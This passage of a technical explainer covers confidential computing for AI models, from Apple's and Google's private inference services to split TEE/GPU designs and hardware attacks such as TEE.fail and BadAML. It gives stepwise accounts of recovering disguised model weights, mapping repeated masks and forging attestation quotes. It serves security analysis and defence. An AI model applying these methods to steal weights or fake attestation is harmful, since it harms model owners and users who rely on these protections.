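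Apple then has to stop phones from accepting the old releases. An append-only log keeps them forever, so phones must require more than a release's presence in the log before trusting it. Otherwise, PCC would be open to the outdated-software attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Apple needs a separate way to withdraw approval, and phones need to receive the withdrawal promptly.

Measurements also don't reveal a takeover after the software has loaded, a risk that Apple reduces by design. Its own nodes have no remote shell, the tool that administrators normally use to enter a server, and their signed-code rules prevent new programs from loading. On Google Cloud, the system regularly replaces the shared inference software with a fresh copy after a short time, so an attacker who has taken over only that copy loses control at the next replacement. The attacker could regain it by sending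 the same malicious request again, unless Apple has fixed the bug. The phone can't verify any of these protections from the hash alone, so it relies on researchers having checked that the approved software contains them.

### Expert review and promised source code

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on personal data. A technical brief from Google describes a chain of trust in which the user's device connects to a front-end server protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and that server connects to machines with Google's TPU chips only after they pass attestation. As with Apple's transitive trust, the device relies on the front-end server to check the TPU machines.

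Google hired the security company NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days reviewing the service. Google supplied documentation, directed the reviewers to relevant code and answered their questions in a dedicated chat. Among other things, the reviewers examined whether a crash could expose private data and whether the rules on outgoing data were sound.

A review like this can examine code and settings that a company will not publish, but readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement and accept the limits of their assignment. The AMD-based confidential platform was out of scope, and NCC Group noted limited coverage of several other components, including attestation and encryption between the front end and the model servers, the relay that hides users' addresses, and the transparency log. Users depend on these components to verify the service themselves.

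Google's attestation chain starts with the AMD platform. Google Cloud's bulletins for April 2026 describe two flaws in AMD's firmware that could let a malicious hypervisor interfere with a protected virtual machine. Even a perfect review of Google's own code would not have found these flaws. Google had applied fixes for both.

The review also covers only the 2025 software. According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google now plans to let the service remember information between sessions, which the earlier service was designed not to do. The user's devices will hold the keys to this memory, and new server code will decrypt it temporarily on a protected server to answer a request. In September Google published an updated technical brief, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. The record and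 the audit could provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. If auditors state the hash of the version they examined, a device or a researcher can tell whether the running software is that version or a later, unreviewed one.

Apple has also commissioned an independent examination, which it describes as covering the controls over the system that provisions PCC servers. The examination provides evidence about how machines enter the fleet, but it does not replace a review of the code that handles requests.

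Cohere offers less to inspect so far. It launched the encrypted version of its Model Vault in September 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published the promised serving software. A customer can confirm that a server is running the program whose hash Cohere supplied, but until the code is public, the customer must rely on Cohere's account of what that program does with a prompt.

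## Protecting only part of a model

Apple and Google run whole models on confidential servers, but a phone, a car or an older office server may have only a small TEE, next to a fast GPU or AI chip with no confidential mode. Researchers have therefore tried splitting the model. The TEE keeps a few private components, and the GPU or AI chip does most of the arithmetic, where the machine's owner can see it.

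Memory is the tightest limit on small devices. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that ARM's TrustZone typically offers 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory, and SGX on a personal computer about 128. A single matrix from one of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B takes up 112 megabytes. Confidential virtual machines have enough memory but compute on the CPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature confidential GPUs are largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server chips. An owner who can get those chips can protect the whole model and usually loses only a few per cent of its speed.

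### Blinding the input

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector of activations x. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, lets an untrusted GPU do this without seeing x. The technique is called blinding:

1. Before any request arrives, the TEE picks a random vector r and computes Wr.
2. When it needs Wx, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r).
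4. The TEE subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx.

Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), an input x = (5, 2) and a mask r = (7, 6).

| Quantity | Value | Visible on the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (5, 2) | No |
| Mask r | (7, 6) | No |
| Correction Wr | (20, 45) | No |
| Masked input x + r | (12, 8) | Yes |
| GPU's result W(x + r) | (32, 68) | Yes |
| Recovered result Wx | (12, 23) | No |
| Weights W | (2, 1), (3, 4) | Yes |

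The operator sees (12, 8), which could equally come from x = (1, 1) with the mask (11, 7). Slalom works with whole numbers modulo a large prime and picks the mask r uniformly at random from all possible values, so the masked input reveals nothing about x. But the GPU needs W to do the multiplication, so the operator can read every number in it. Blinding therefore protects a data owner from an operator who is allowed to know the weights, but it does not protect a model owner.

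Each mask r is safe to use only once. If the TEE reused it for a second input, the operator could subtract one masked input from the other and get the exact difference between the original inputs. Blinding saves time only because Wr can be computed in advance. It doesn't reduce the total work, since computing Wr takes as long as computing Wx.

### Hiding prompts from the provider with SpliTEE

Blinding suits a provider that owns the model and wants to assure users that it can't read their prompts. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) does this with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU in the same computer. It assumes that the provider watches the GPU but lets it compute correctly, and it leaves out the check that lets Slalom detect wrong results.

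Slalom's modular arithmetic requires rounding both weights and inputs to small whole numbers, which changes the model's answers. SpliTEE instead adds random noise in the floating-point format that the model already uses. It sets the amount by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from noisy data:

standard deviation of the noise = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that the hidden vector can change when one token of the prompt changes, and the provider chooses ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy, but also more rounding error, because a computer loses digits when it adds a large number and later subtracts it. For one matrix in each layer, the noise would have to be so large that these errors would spoil the output, so SpliTEE keeps that multiplication in the TEE.

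Batan Arachchige and colleagues generated 200-token answers to 100 prompts and compared them with the unprotected model's answers. In the first row, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and ε averages 0.077.

| Protection | Identical answers | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SpliTEE, ε = 1/√n | 10% | 95.6% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 0.5 | 67% | 99.4% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 1 | 84% | 99.7% |
| SpliTEE, ε = 10 | 100% | 100% |
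| Slalom's method | 0% | 93.1% |

The privacy test used a language model trained to reconstruct prompts from the vectors that the GPU receives. Without noise, the reconstructions were 79.9% similar in meaning to the originals. With ε = 1, the figure fell to 5.3%, even when the attacker had trained on noisy vectors. The attacker still got some tokens right, but not as many as two unrelated prompts have in common. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 but succeeded at 2,500.

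The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Batan Arachchige and colleagues state it for a single offloaded operation, where a prompt of n tokens has a total privacy loss of √n × ε, or 10 for 100 tokens at ε = 1. Their model offloads 169 multiplications. If each used its own mask, the total for the same prompt would be about √(169 × 100), or 130, before the model generated any answer. They acknowledge that a full count should include every offload, but say this would require an overwhelming amount of noise. The main support for ε = 1 is therefore that their attack failed, but the attack combined at most three vectors from one layer, while a provider sees vectors from all 28 layers.

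SpliTEE is about twice as fast as running everything in the TDX virtual machine. For an 800-token answer from Qwen3-4B, it cut the time from almost 83 seconds to at most 36. On Llama 3.2 3B, it still took 8.4 times as long on average as the unprotected GPU. A confidential GPU loses far less speed, so a provider with one has little reason to split the model.

The masks also take up space. For the last multiplication alone, each new token needs a mask of 3,072 numbers and a correction of 128,256 numbers. At four bytes per number, an 800-token answer uses up about 420 megabytes of masks and corrections. The TEE could encrypt unused masks and keep them on an ordinary disk.

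### Hiding some of the layers

A model owner instead needs to keep W itself secret. Early designs put part of a trained model in the TEE and left the other weights readable on the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five of these designs on image classifiers.

The attack exploits the common practice of starting from a public model and training it further on private data. The attacker downloads a public model of the same design and replaces its weights with any that are visible on the GPU. The attacker then queries the protected model with a set of examples less than 1% the size of its training data, and trains the copy on the answers. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a small image model, on a task with 100 categories.

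| What the TEE hid | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| The last layer | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of the layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% |
| The steps between matrix multiplications, with the matrices disguised | 78.5% |
| The whole model | 15.4% |

Hiding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how many are enough. The designs that hide layers or large weights had to keep an average of 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE to reduce theft to the level of the last row, and this removes most of the benefit of splitting. Private training adjusts weights throughout the model, so almost any part left outside the TEE contains some of what the model learned.

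### Disguising the weights

Other designs disguise every weight matrix W before the GPU receives it. The GPU multiplies the input x by W + R, where R is a secret matrix, and the TEE subtracts Rx from the result. If R is completely random, W + R reveals nothing about W. But computing Rx takes the TEE as long as computing Wx, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The TEE can't compute Rx in advance, because x is different every time.

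Designers have therefore used disguises that the TEE can undo cheaply. Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes use only four kinds, alone or in combination. The table describes them by the rows of W, each of which produces one number of the output. (The papers write the multiplication the other way round and speak of columns.)

| Disguise | How the TEE undoes it | What the operator still sees |
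|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | Reorders the output | Every row, in the wrong place |
| Multiply each row by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | The proportions within each row |
| Change a few scattered weights | Subtracts a small correction | Nearly all the weights |
| Add multiples of a few secret vectors to the rows | Subtracts a small correction | Everything outside the directions of those vectors |

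An attacker can exploit these remnants by comparing them with a public base model. Suppose the base has the rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), and private training changes them to (3.1, 4) and (4, −2.8). The TEE doubles the first row, triples the second and swaps them, so the GPU holds (12, −8.4) and (6.2, 8). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The row (6.2, 8) scores above 0.999 against the public row (3, 4) and 0.02 against the other, so the attacker can tell that it was originally the first row. It is also about twice as long as that public row, so the attacker can infer that the multiplier was two and divide by it to recover the private row (3.1, 4).

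Attackers may detect partial disguises even sooner. *MirageNet* (2026) describes how an attacker can sort a matrix's weights and look for breaks in an otherwise smooth curve. The breaks mark the altered weights.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the direction-matching attack in 2025 and proposed a defence called ArrowCloak. It adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every row before shuffling, so a row w becomes

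disguised row = p × w + q × v

with different secret numbers p and q for each row. This changes the directions and defeats the simple comparison. But thousands of rows now share a component in the direction of v, and Liu and colleagues used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find and remove it. They then matched what was left to the public model. They recovered at least 99.92% of the original positions without querying the protected model. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

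ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing it would be as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. That claim requires a proof that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation in notation similar to that of learning with errors. Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but gives the TEE more work. With 512 secret vectors on a small language model, agreement fell to 48%, although the attack still recovered nearly every row's position.

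Zhou and colleagues' own attack, Collapse, works against all four disguises at once. It can benefit when the TEE changes the disguise regularly, a common precaution. The underlying weights stay the same, so the attacker can compare several disguised versions and separate what changes from what doesn't. Across four models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, copies made with Collapse averaged 90% to 91% accuracy against each of five published schemes. Copies made directly from the undisguised weights averaged 91.1%, and copies made without any of the private weights averaged 62.5%.

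Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. It lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form and say they do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed against, so a model owner would be unwise to rely on the new disguise before others have tried attacks designed to break it.

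### Masks that repeat

Saini and colleagues broke a different kind of scheme with an attack that needs no public model. The scheme, which is based on TransLinkGuard, shuffles each matrix and keeps the order secret in the TEE. Once in each layer, the TEE must put the activations into the same secret order before giving them to the GPU, and it blinds them so that the operator can't work out the order.

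Fresh masks made this design far too slow. Llama 3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. A faster version prepares K masks at the start, for example 10, and makes each later mask by adding random multiples of them. That cut the wait to 3.61 seconds. The combined masks look random, but they all lie in a space of only K dimensions, which an operator who controls the TEE's inputs can map:

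1. The operator sends the TEE a vector of zeros slightly more than K times. Each reply consists of nothing but a mask.
2. From these replies, the operator computes a filter that removes any mask the TEE can produce.
3. The operator sends a vector with a single 1 in it, filters the reply and sees where the 1 has moved.
4. Repeating step 3 for every position reveals the secret order, which unlocks the weights.

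This took about six minutes for one layer of Llama 3 8B. A larger K only requires sending more zeros, and a TEE with 128 megabytes can hold at most about 56 masks per layer.

The safe alternative is to prepare a new mask for every token in advance, as SpliTEE does. In Saini and colleagues' test, computing the correction took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or about 2.2 seconds per token across 32 layers. Eight hours of preparation would cover roughly 13,000 tokens and require about 30 gigabytes of storage. That might be enough for a device that answers a few questions a day, but a busy server would quickly run out of masks.

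### Keeping a private adapter in the TEE

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, splits the model before private training begins, so it doesn't need to disguise private weights. The GPU holds a public model that never changes. All the private training goes into small additional layers, called slices, which stay in the TEE. The operator can read every weight on the GPU, but those weights are already public.

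The same idea works for an adapter. In the common method called LoRA, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the public matrix and B and A are two thin private ones. For a model with a width of 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns.

| Part | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Public matrix W₀ | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| Private adapter, B and A | 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 |

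The private part is 0.78% of the size of the public part. The GPU computes W₀x, and the TEE computes B(Ax) and adds the two results. The owner can deliver the adapter encrypted and release its key after checking a quote, as with a whole model. The quote needs to cover only the TEE, since the design assumes that the operator can read the GPU.

However, hiding B and A is not enough if the operator can see what goes into the adapter and what comes out. In a toy case of width 2, suppose the input (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (4, 2). Those two outputs are the columns of BA, so the operator now has the whole adapter. At full width, the operator collects 4,096 independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the matching outputs as the columns of Z. Then

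Z = BAX, so BA = ZX⁻¹

Each token that passes through the layer supplies one pair, so a few long documents could be enough. Real activations resemble one another, which makes an exact solution harder, but an approximate one may be good enough for the kinds of text the operator cares about. The operator doesn't need to separate B from A, because their product gives the same results.

The TEE therefore has to blind x before the GPU multiplies it by W₀. It also has to run the steps between the matrix multiplications, such as normalisation and activation functions, because these don't work on blinded numbers. They are a small part of the computation, about 1.5% in the networks that Zhang and colleagues discuss. The TEE still needs the corrections W₀r to remove the masks, but the model owner can compute these on its own machines and send them.

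TEESlice follows these rules and applies a one-time mask to each input to the GPU. In the ResNet18 test above, the attacker's copy reached 10.9% accuracy, no better than when the TEE hid the whole model. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average. The split ResNet18 ran six to eight times as fast as a ResNet18 entirely inside SGX, but at less than a quarter of the speed of an unprotected GPU. For the two larger of the three model types, the protected versions were about as accurate as the originals.

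The 2025 and 2026 attacks described above target disguised weights or repeated masks, so they don't break a design that keeps all private weights inside the TEE and never reuses a mask. A TEESlice system that saved time by recombining a few masks would probably be vulnerable to Saini and colleagues' filter. The operator could then recover most of each hidden input and begin solving for the slices.

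The approach also requires a public base model. A company that trained its own model from scratch has nothing it can safely leave on the GPU. An adapter also can't always match retraining all the weights, so the owner may have to accept a somewhat worse model in exchange for protection.

### SecureInfer's choice of components

Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, apply partitioning to a language model, using an SGX enclave and an ordinary NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU. Their table of components assigns the work as follows:

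| Where it runs | Components |
|---|---|
| SGX enclave | The matrices that produce the attention mechanism's queries, keys and values; the attention multiplication; the feed-forward matrices; LoRA adapters |
| GPU | Token embeddings, activation functions, additions and element-by-element multiplications |
| CPU outside the enclave | Input and output |

Their summary describes a different division, in which the enclave runs the activation functions and other non-linear steps, and the GPU performs the remaining matrix multiplications in blinded form. If the GPU applies the activation functions, it has to receive their inputs unblinded. It would then have both the input to the last feed-forward matrix of each layer and, when it adds the result to the layer's running total, the output. An operator who recorded enough of these pairs could solve for the matrix, as with the adapter. The division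 in the summary would avoid this.

Nayan and colleagues tested a customised LLaMA-2 with only four layers, on sequences of 300 tokens.

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Delay before first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 | 57 ms |
| SecureInfer | 8.44 | 123 ms |
| TEE only | 1.81 | 564 ms |

SecureInfer is 4.7 times as fast as using the TEE alone and about half as fast as using the GPU alone. A full LLaMA-2 has at least 32 layers, and more layers would use more of the enclave's limited memory.

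SecureInfer's extraction tests measure the effect of its random changes to the model's outputs, not the effect of splitting the model between a TEE and a GPU. The attacker sent 1,000 queries and trained a smaller model, TinyLlama, on the answers. Without any defence, the copy matched 82.6% of the original's tokens. With SecureInfer, it matched 56.4%, and its score for overlapping phrases fell from 0.45 to below 0.12, slightly lower than the undefended test's baseline. Moving the matrices doesn't change the answers to an attacker's queries, so the improvement must come from the random changes, which could also be added to a model with no TEE. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary user access and report no test in which someone records the GPU's memory, although an operator could do this.

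## TEE.fail and attacks by whoever holds the machine

Attacking a TEE's encrypted memory takes special equipment, and earlier researchers estimated that recording a server's memory traffic would cost about $170,000. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC showed that hobbyists could do it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how this equipment was used to steal the key that an Intel server needs to prove it is running a genuine TEE.

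The attacker places a device called an interposer between a memory module and the motherboard, and records the encrypted data passing between them. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which the machine's operator can do. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's 5th-generation Xeon processors, with SGX and TDX, and AMD's Zen 5 processors, with SEV-SNP. These processors use DDR5, a newer type of server memory that no published attack of this kind had reached before. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

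### Recognising a value without decrypting it

The processor encrypts memory in small blocks, by a rule that takes three inputs:

ciphertext = Enc(key, address, contents)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, all three inputs are the same, and so is the ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no flag at one address:

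| Moment | Flag | Ciphertext that the attacker records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8C41 |
| 2 | 1 | F207 |
| 3 | 0 | 8C41 |
| 4 | 0 | 8C41 |

An attacker who knows that the program starts with the flag at 0 can read all four values without the encryption key. For data with more possible values, the attacker builds a dictionary of the ciphertexts that known values produce, then looks up the ciphertexts that the program reads later.

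*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the older SGX on personal computers resisted such attacks because one input to the encryption changed with every write. That design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped it on servers so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte.

The dictionary only works for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of weights holds eight two-byte numbers, which have far too many possible combinations to list, so the dictionary is a poor way to copy a model directly. It works much better for stealing cryptographic keys. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an attacker needs only a few secret bits to undermine the whole security model.

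### From one signature to the signing key

Intel's quotes use a standard type of digital signature called ECDSA. Each signature needs a fresh secret number k, and anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out the permanent signing key. A toy version shows why. Let d be the signing key, h the hash of the message and r a public number that depends on k. The signature consists of r and

s = (h + r × d) / k

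With d = 7, k = 5, h = 4 and r = 3, s is 25 / 5 = 5. Everybody can see h, r and s. An attacker who also knows k computes

d = (s × k − h) / r = (25 − 4) / 3 = 7

Real signatures use the same formula with numbers of 256 bits and keep only remainders after dividing by a fixed prime.

To produce a signature, the program processes k a few bits at a time, reading an entry from a small table for each group of bits. The entries have recognisable ciphertexts, so the sequence of reads reveals k. Chuang and colleagues used a single signing operation to recover an Intel Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation key that signs a machine's quotes. The machine was fully updated and passed Intel's verification with the highest trust status.

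On AMD, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential virtual machine. They did so even though the library's code was "constant-time", meaning written to prevent leaks through timing. AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but has no effect on a device attached to the memory. The researchers do not report taking AMD's own attestation key, which belongs to a separate secure processor on the chip.

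### What a forged quote can obtain

Reading one server's memory exposes the secrets that are in it at the time. With Intel's certification key, the attacker can certify an attestation key of their own and sign quotes for software that never ran in a TEE. Suppose the attacker sends such a quote to the key management service in Anthropic's design:

| Check | Result for the forged quote |
|---|---|
| Signatures lead back to Intel | Passes, because Intel certified the stolen key |
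| Firmware is current | Passes, because the key came from an updated machine |
| Measurements match the approved loader | Passes, because the attacker copied the approved values |
| Nonce is the one just sent | Passes, because the attacker inserted it |
| Quote includes the requester's public key | Passes, but the attacker made that key pair on an ordinary computer |

The service encrypts the model's data key with the attacker's public key and sends it. The attacker can then decrypt the model if they have a copy of the encrypted weights. They don't need to compromise the server that normally runs the model, because they can steal the certification key from any Intel server they own. The same key works against every model owner who accepts any genuine Intel machine, until Intel revokes it.

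Forged quotes also undermine GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no TEE protection. The verifier had relied on software in the CPU's TEE to show that the GPU belonged to the same machine, but that software was not there.

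Securing Intel's certification key would not be enough. In a test on Secret Network, a blockchain whose programs work on hidden data, the researchers took a node's private key directly from its enclave, without attacking the attestation key, and used it to get the network's master key. An operator could presumably target the loader's private key in Anthropic's design the same way, since that key decrypts the message containing the data key.

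TEE.fail also demonstrates a successful attack on BuilderNet, a TDX-based Ethereum system. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the test used a non-production instance in a laboratory and that the attack does not apply to the production system. The reply is fair because BuilderNet admits only operators it has approved, but this means that BuilderNet's security depends on knowing who runs the machines.

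### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks on the older DDR4 memory appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, came from the same universities as TEE.fail and also records memory traffic. According to SC Media, it extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could use the key to fake proofs of storage on the Crust network, where nodes earn trust by showing that they hold other people's files.

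Battering RAM changes memory traffic instead of only recording it. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the attack.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
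|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Action | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Affected TEEs | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

Intel says its optional authentication codes for memory give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the codes cannot detect WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks leave the memory unchanged.

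### Whether guarded buildings are enough

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. Both vendors had excluded sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models before these results, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already concluded that users must therefore trust the place where the machine is kept.

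For a large cloud company this is a reasonable thing to ask. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone who works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. A thief would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a working server and get the data out, and several people would probably know about it. Once the equipment is installed, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the post, or three according to a press report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The guards therefore have to keep a dishonest employee away from the server, because they can't count on having time to interrupt the attack.

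The post describes secret government orders as a quieter threat than a break-in and gives the US national security letter as an example. The example is weak because these letters cover records like subscriber and billing details, not the contents of a server's memory. Another kind of legal order might still compel a cloud company to help.

A small hosting company may guard its servers just as well, but the model owner has to visit or rely on an auditor to find out. At a small company, the person who administers the host software may also replace memory modules, so one dishonest employee could have everything the attack requires.

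The vendors' reply does not help when a customer holds a competitor's weights. The customer owns the building, employs the guards, controls the kernel and can spend months on an attack. Equipment for $1,000 is cheap compared with a model that cost millions to train. The customer could also steal a key from another Intel machine without touching the model owner's server, unless the key broker accepts only listed machines. Current server TEEs do not meet RAND's condition that a TEE withstand physical attack, so a model owner who needs that protection should keep the machines in its own building or a neutral data centre.

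Every additional site also adds risk. If each of n customers has an independent probability p of extracting the weights, the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and 20 customers, this is about 18%. The post makes the same point about blockchain networks, where running a program at several companies helps expose a wrong result, but every company that holds a secret is another place it can be stolen from.

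### Isolation, measurement and custody

The post separates three claims that discussions of TEEs often treat as one.

| Claim | Usual evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution: the operator cannot read or change the TEE's memory | The vendor's certificate for the chip | An interposer |
| Measured software: the TEE loaded the approved program | The hashes in the quote | A forged quote |
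| Physical custody: a trustworthy organisation controls the machine | None in an ordinary quote | Theft, resale or a dishonest owner |

TEE.fail shows that isolation and measurement depend on who physically holds the machine. Someone with physical possession can break the isolation, steal the attestation key, and use it to fake measurements. A relying party therefore needs evidence, separate from the attestation quote, of who holds the machine.

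Before the attacks, many blockchain networks admitted anyone with a valid attestation quote. According to the post, every network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them afterwards.

### Endorsing the owner

A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who controls a particular machine. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft internet standard by three Intel employees, specify its format. It works as follows:

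1. The owner reads the machine's identifier, which also appears in the certificate that Intel issues for the machine.
2. The owner, or someone who vouches for the owner, signs a file with that identifier, the owner's name and the dates between which the endorsement is valid.
3. The verifier checks the quote as usual and compares its identifier with the one in the endorsement.
4. If they match exactly, the verifier passes the owner's name to the relying party, which decides whether to trust that owner.

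This stops the forgery described above. The attacker can put any measurements in a forged quote, but Intel's certificate for the stolen key names the machine the key came from, and the attacker cannot change that name without Intel's signature. Google and Microsoft also have not endorsed a server in the attacker's workshop. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its fleet should help in the same way.

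The endorsement is reliable only if the owner keeps accurate records. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. The format has no built-in way to withdraw an endorsement early. If a cloud company endorses a server for five years and sells it after three, a buyer who extracts the key could sign quotes that appear to come from the cloud company for the remaining two. A factory reset before the sale prevents this by giving the machine a new identifier.

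A cloud company may also buy a server whose previous owner has stolen its key. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset machines when they install them.

A POE also identifies a machine's owner, but not where the machine is or how well the owner guards it. When the customer is the suspected thief, a truthful POE would only confirm that the customer has the server. A POE becomes useful to the model owner if a neutral data centre signs it.

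The Ritual post's description of POE as a specification without working tools is now out of date. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts machine identifiers, and Sakurai reports that Intel ships POE with its attestation software.

The post also overlooks AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD issues the material for this key to a registered cloud company, which installs it on its machines. Reports signed with the key therefore identify the company. Sakurai reads AMD's documents as offering the key only to cloud companies, so a bank or hospital could not use it.

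Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation sign identifiers for Intel, AMD and Arm machines with ordinary certificates. Checking a signed identifier added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX or SGX quote. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance does not depend on the operator's own word. Its members keep a signed registry that links chips to verified locations, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. The Ritual post describes three levels of checking:

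| Level | Method | In use when the post appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a named company controls the hardware | Yes |
| 2 | A separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, links the TEE to the data centre | No |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | No |

Human witnesses are hard to scale to thousands of servers, and somebody could move a machine the day after they see it. The second level uses the method in *Proof of Cloud*. According to Sakurai, its virtual security chip takes about 300 milliseconds to produce evidence and its physical one takes about 550. That is slow compared with a certificate check, but it hardly matters when a server attests only at start-up. Sakurai's stronger objection is that the security chip gives attackers another component to target.

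### BadAML and tables from the host

Good custody does not protect a guest virtual machine from the host's software. When the guest starts, the host gives it tables that describe its virtual hardware, in a format called ACPI. The tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious host can use these programs to write its own code into the kernel's memory.

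The TEE does not block this because the guest's own kernel does the writing. The quote does not change either, so a key management service could release a model's key to a virtual machine that the host had already taken over. Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows. An administrator can carry it out from a keyboard, so guards and cameras would not detect anything unusual.

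One proposed remedy runs the table programs in a sandbox that restricts which memory they can reach. It worked on 18 types of cloud virtual machine. The flaw has also affected Contrast, a product that runs confidential containers. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces a 2026 security advisory for it.

Measuring the tables is another possible defence. According to the Ritual post, Intel's virtual firmware can record them in the first of TDX's run-time registers if the operator configures it correctly. The verifier then needs reference values, but the tables vary with memory size, processor count and attached devices, so a model owner would have to approve a value for each configuration or allow only a few configurations.

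### What three cloud companies attest

The Ritual post compares what customers of the three largest cloud companies can verify about location and firmware. The comparison is also useful to a model owner, though the post's author favours systems that blockchain programs can check directly, and Ritual uses Phala's dstack, a competing service.

| | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Nitro Enclaves |
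|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company runs the machine | None for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines | A Microsoft certificate for the machine's virtual security chip | Amazon's signature on the attestation document |
| Firmware beneath the customer's software | Google publishes the binary and signs its measurement | Microsoft publishes the source code | Amazon's own hypervisor provides the isolation |
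| What remains unverifiable | Whether the binary matches any source code, since Google has published none | Whether the running binary matches the published source | Whether Amazon's hypervisor keeps Amazon out |

A TDX quote from a Google VM doesn't show that the machine is in Google's data centre, because anyone can download Google's firmware, run it on their own TDX server and get a quote that looks the same. The post reported that Google was working on a way to link TDX quotes to its own machines. Google already signs tokens for Confidential Space, but that managed service accepts only containers. Google publishes no signed reference values for its ACPI tables, so a customer who checks the firmware's measurement could still miss a BadAML attack.

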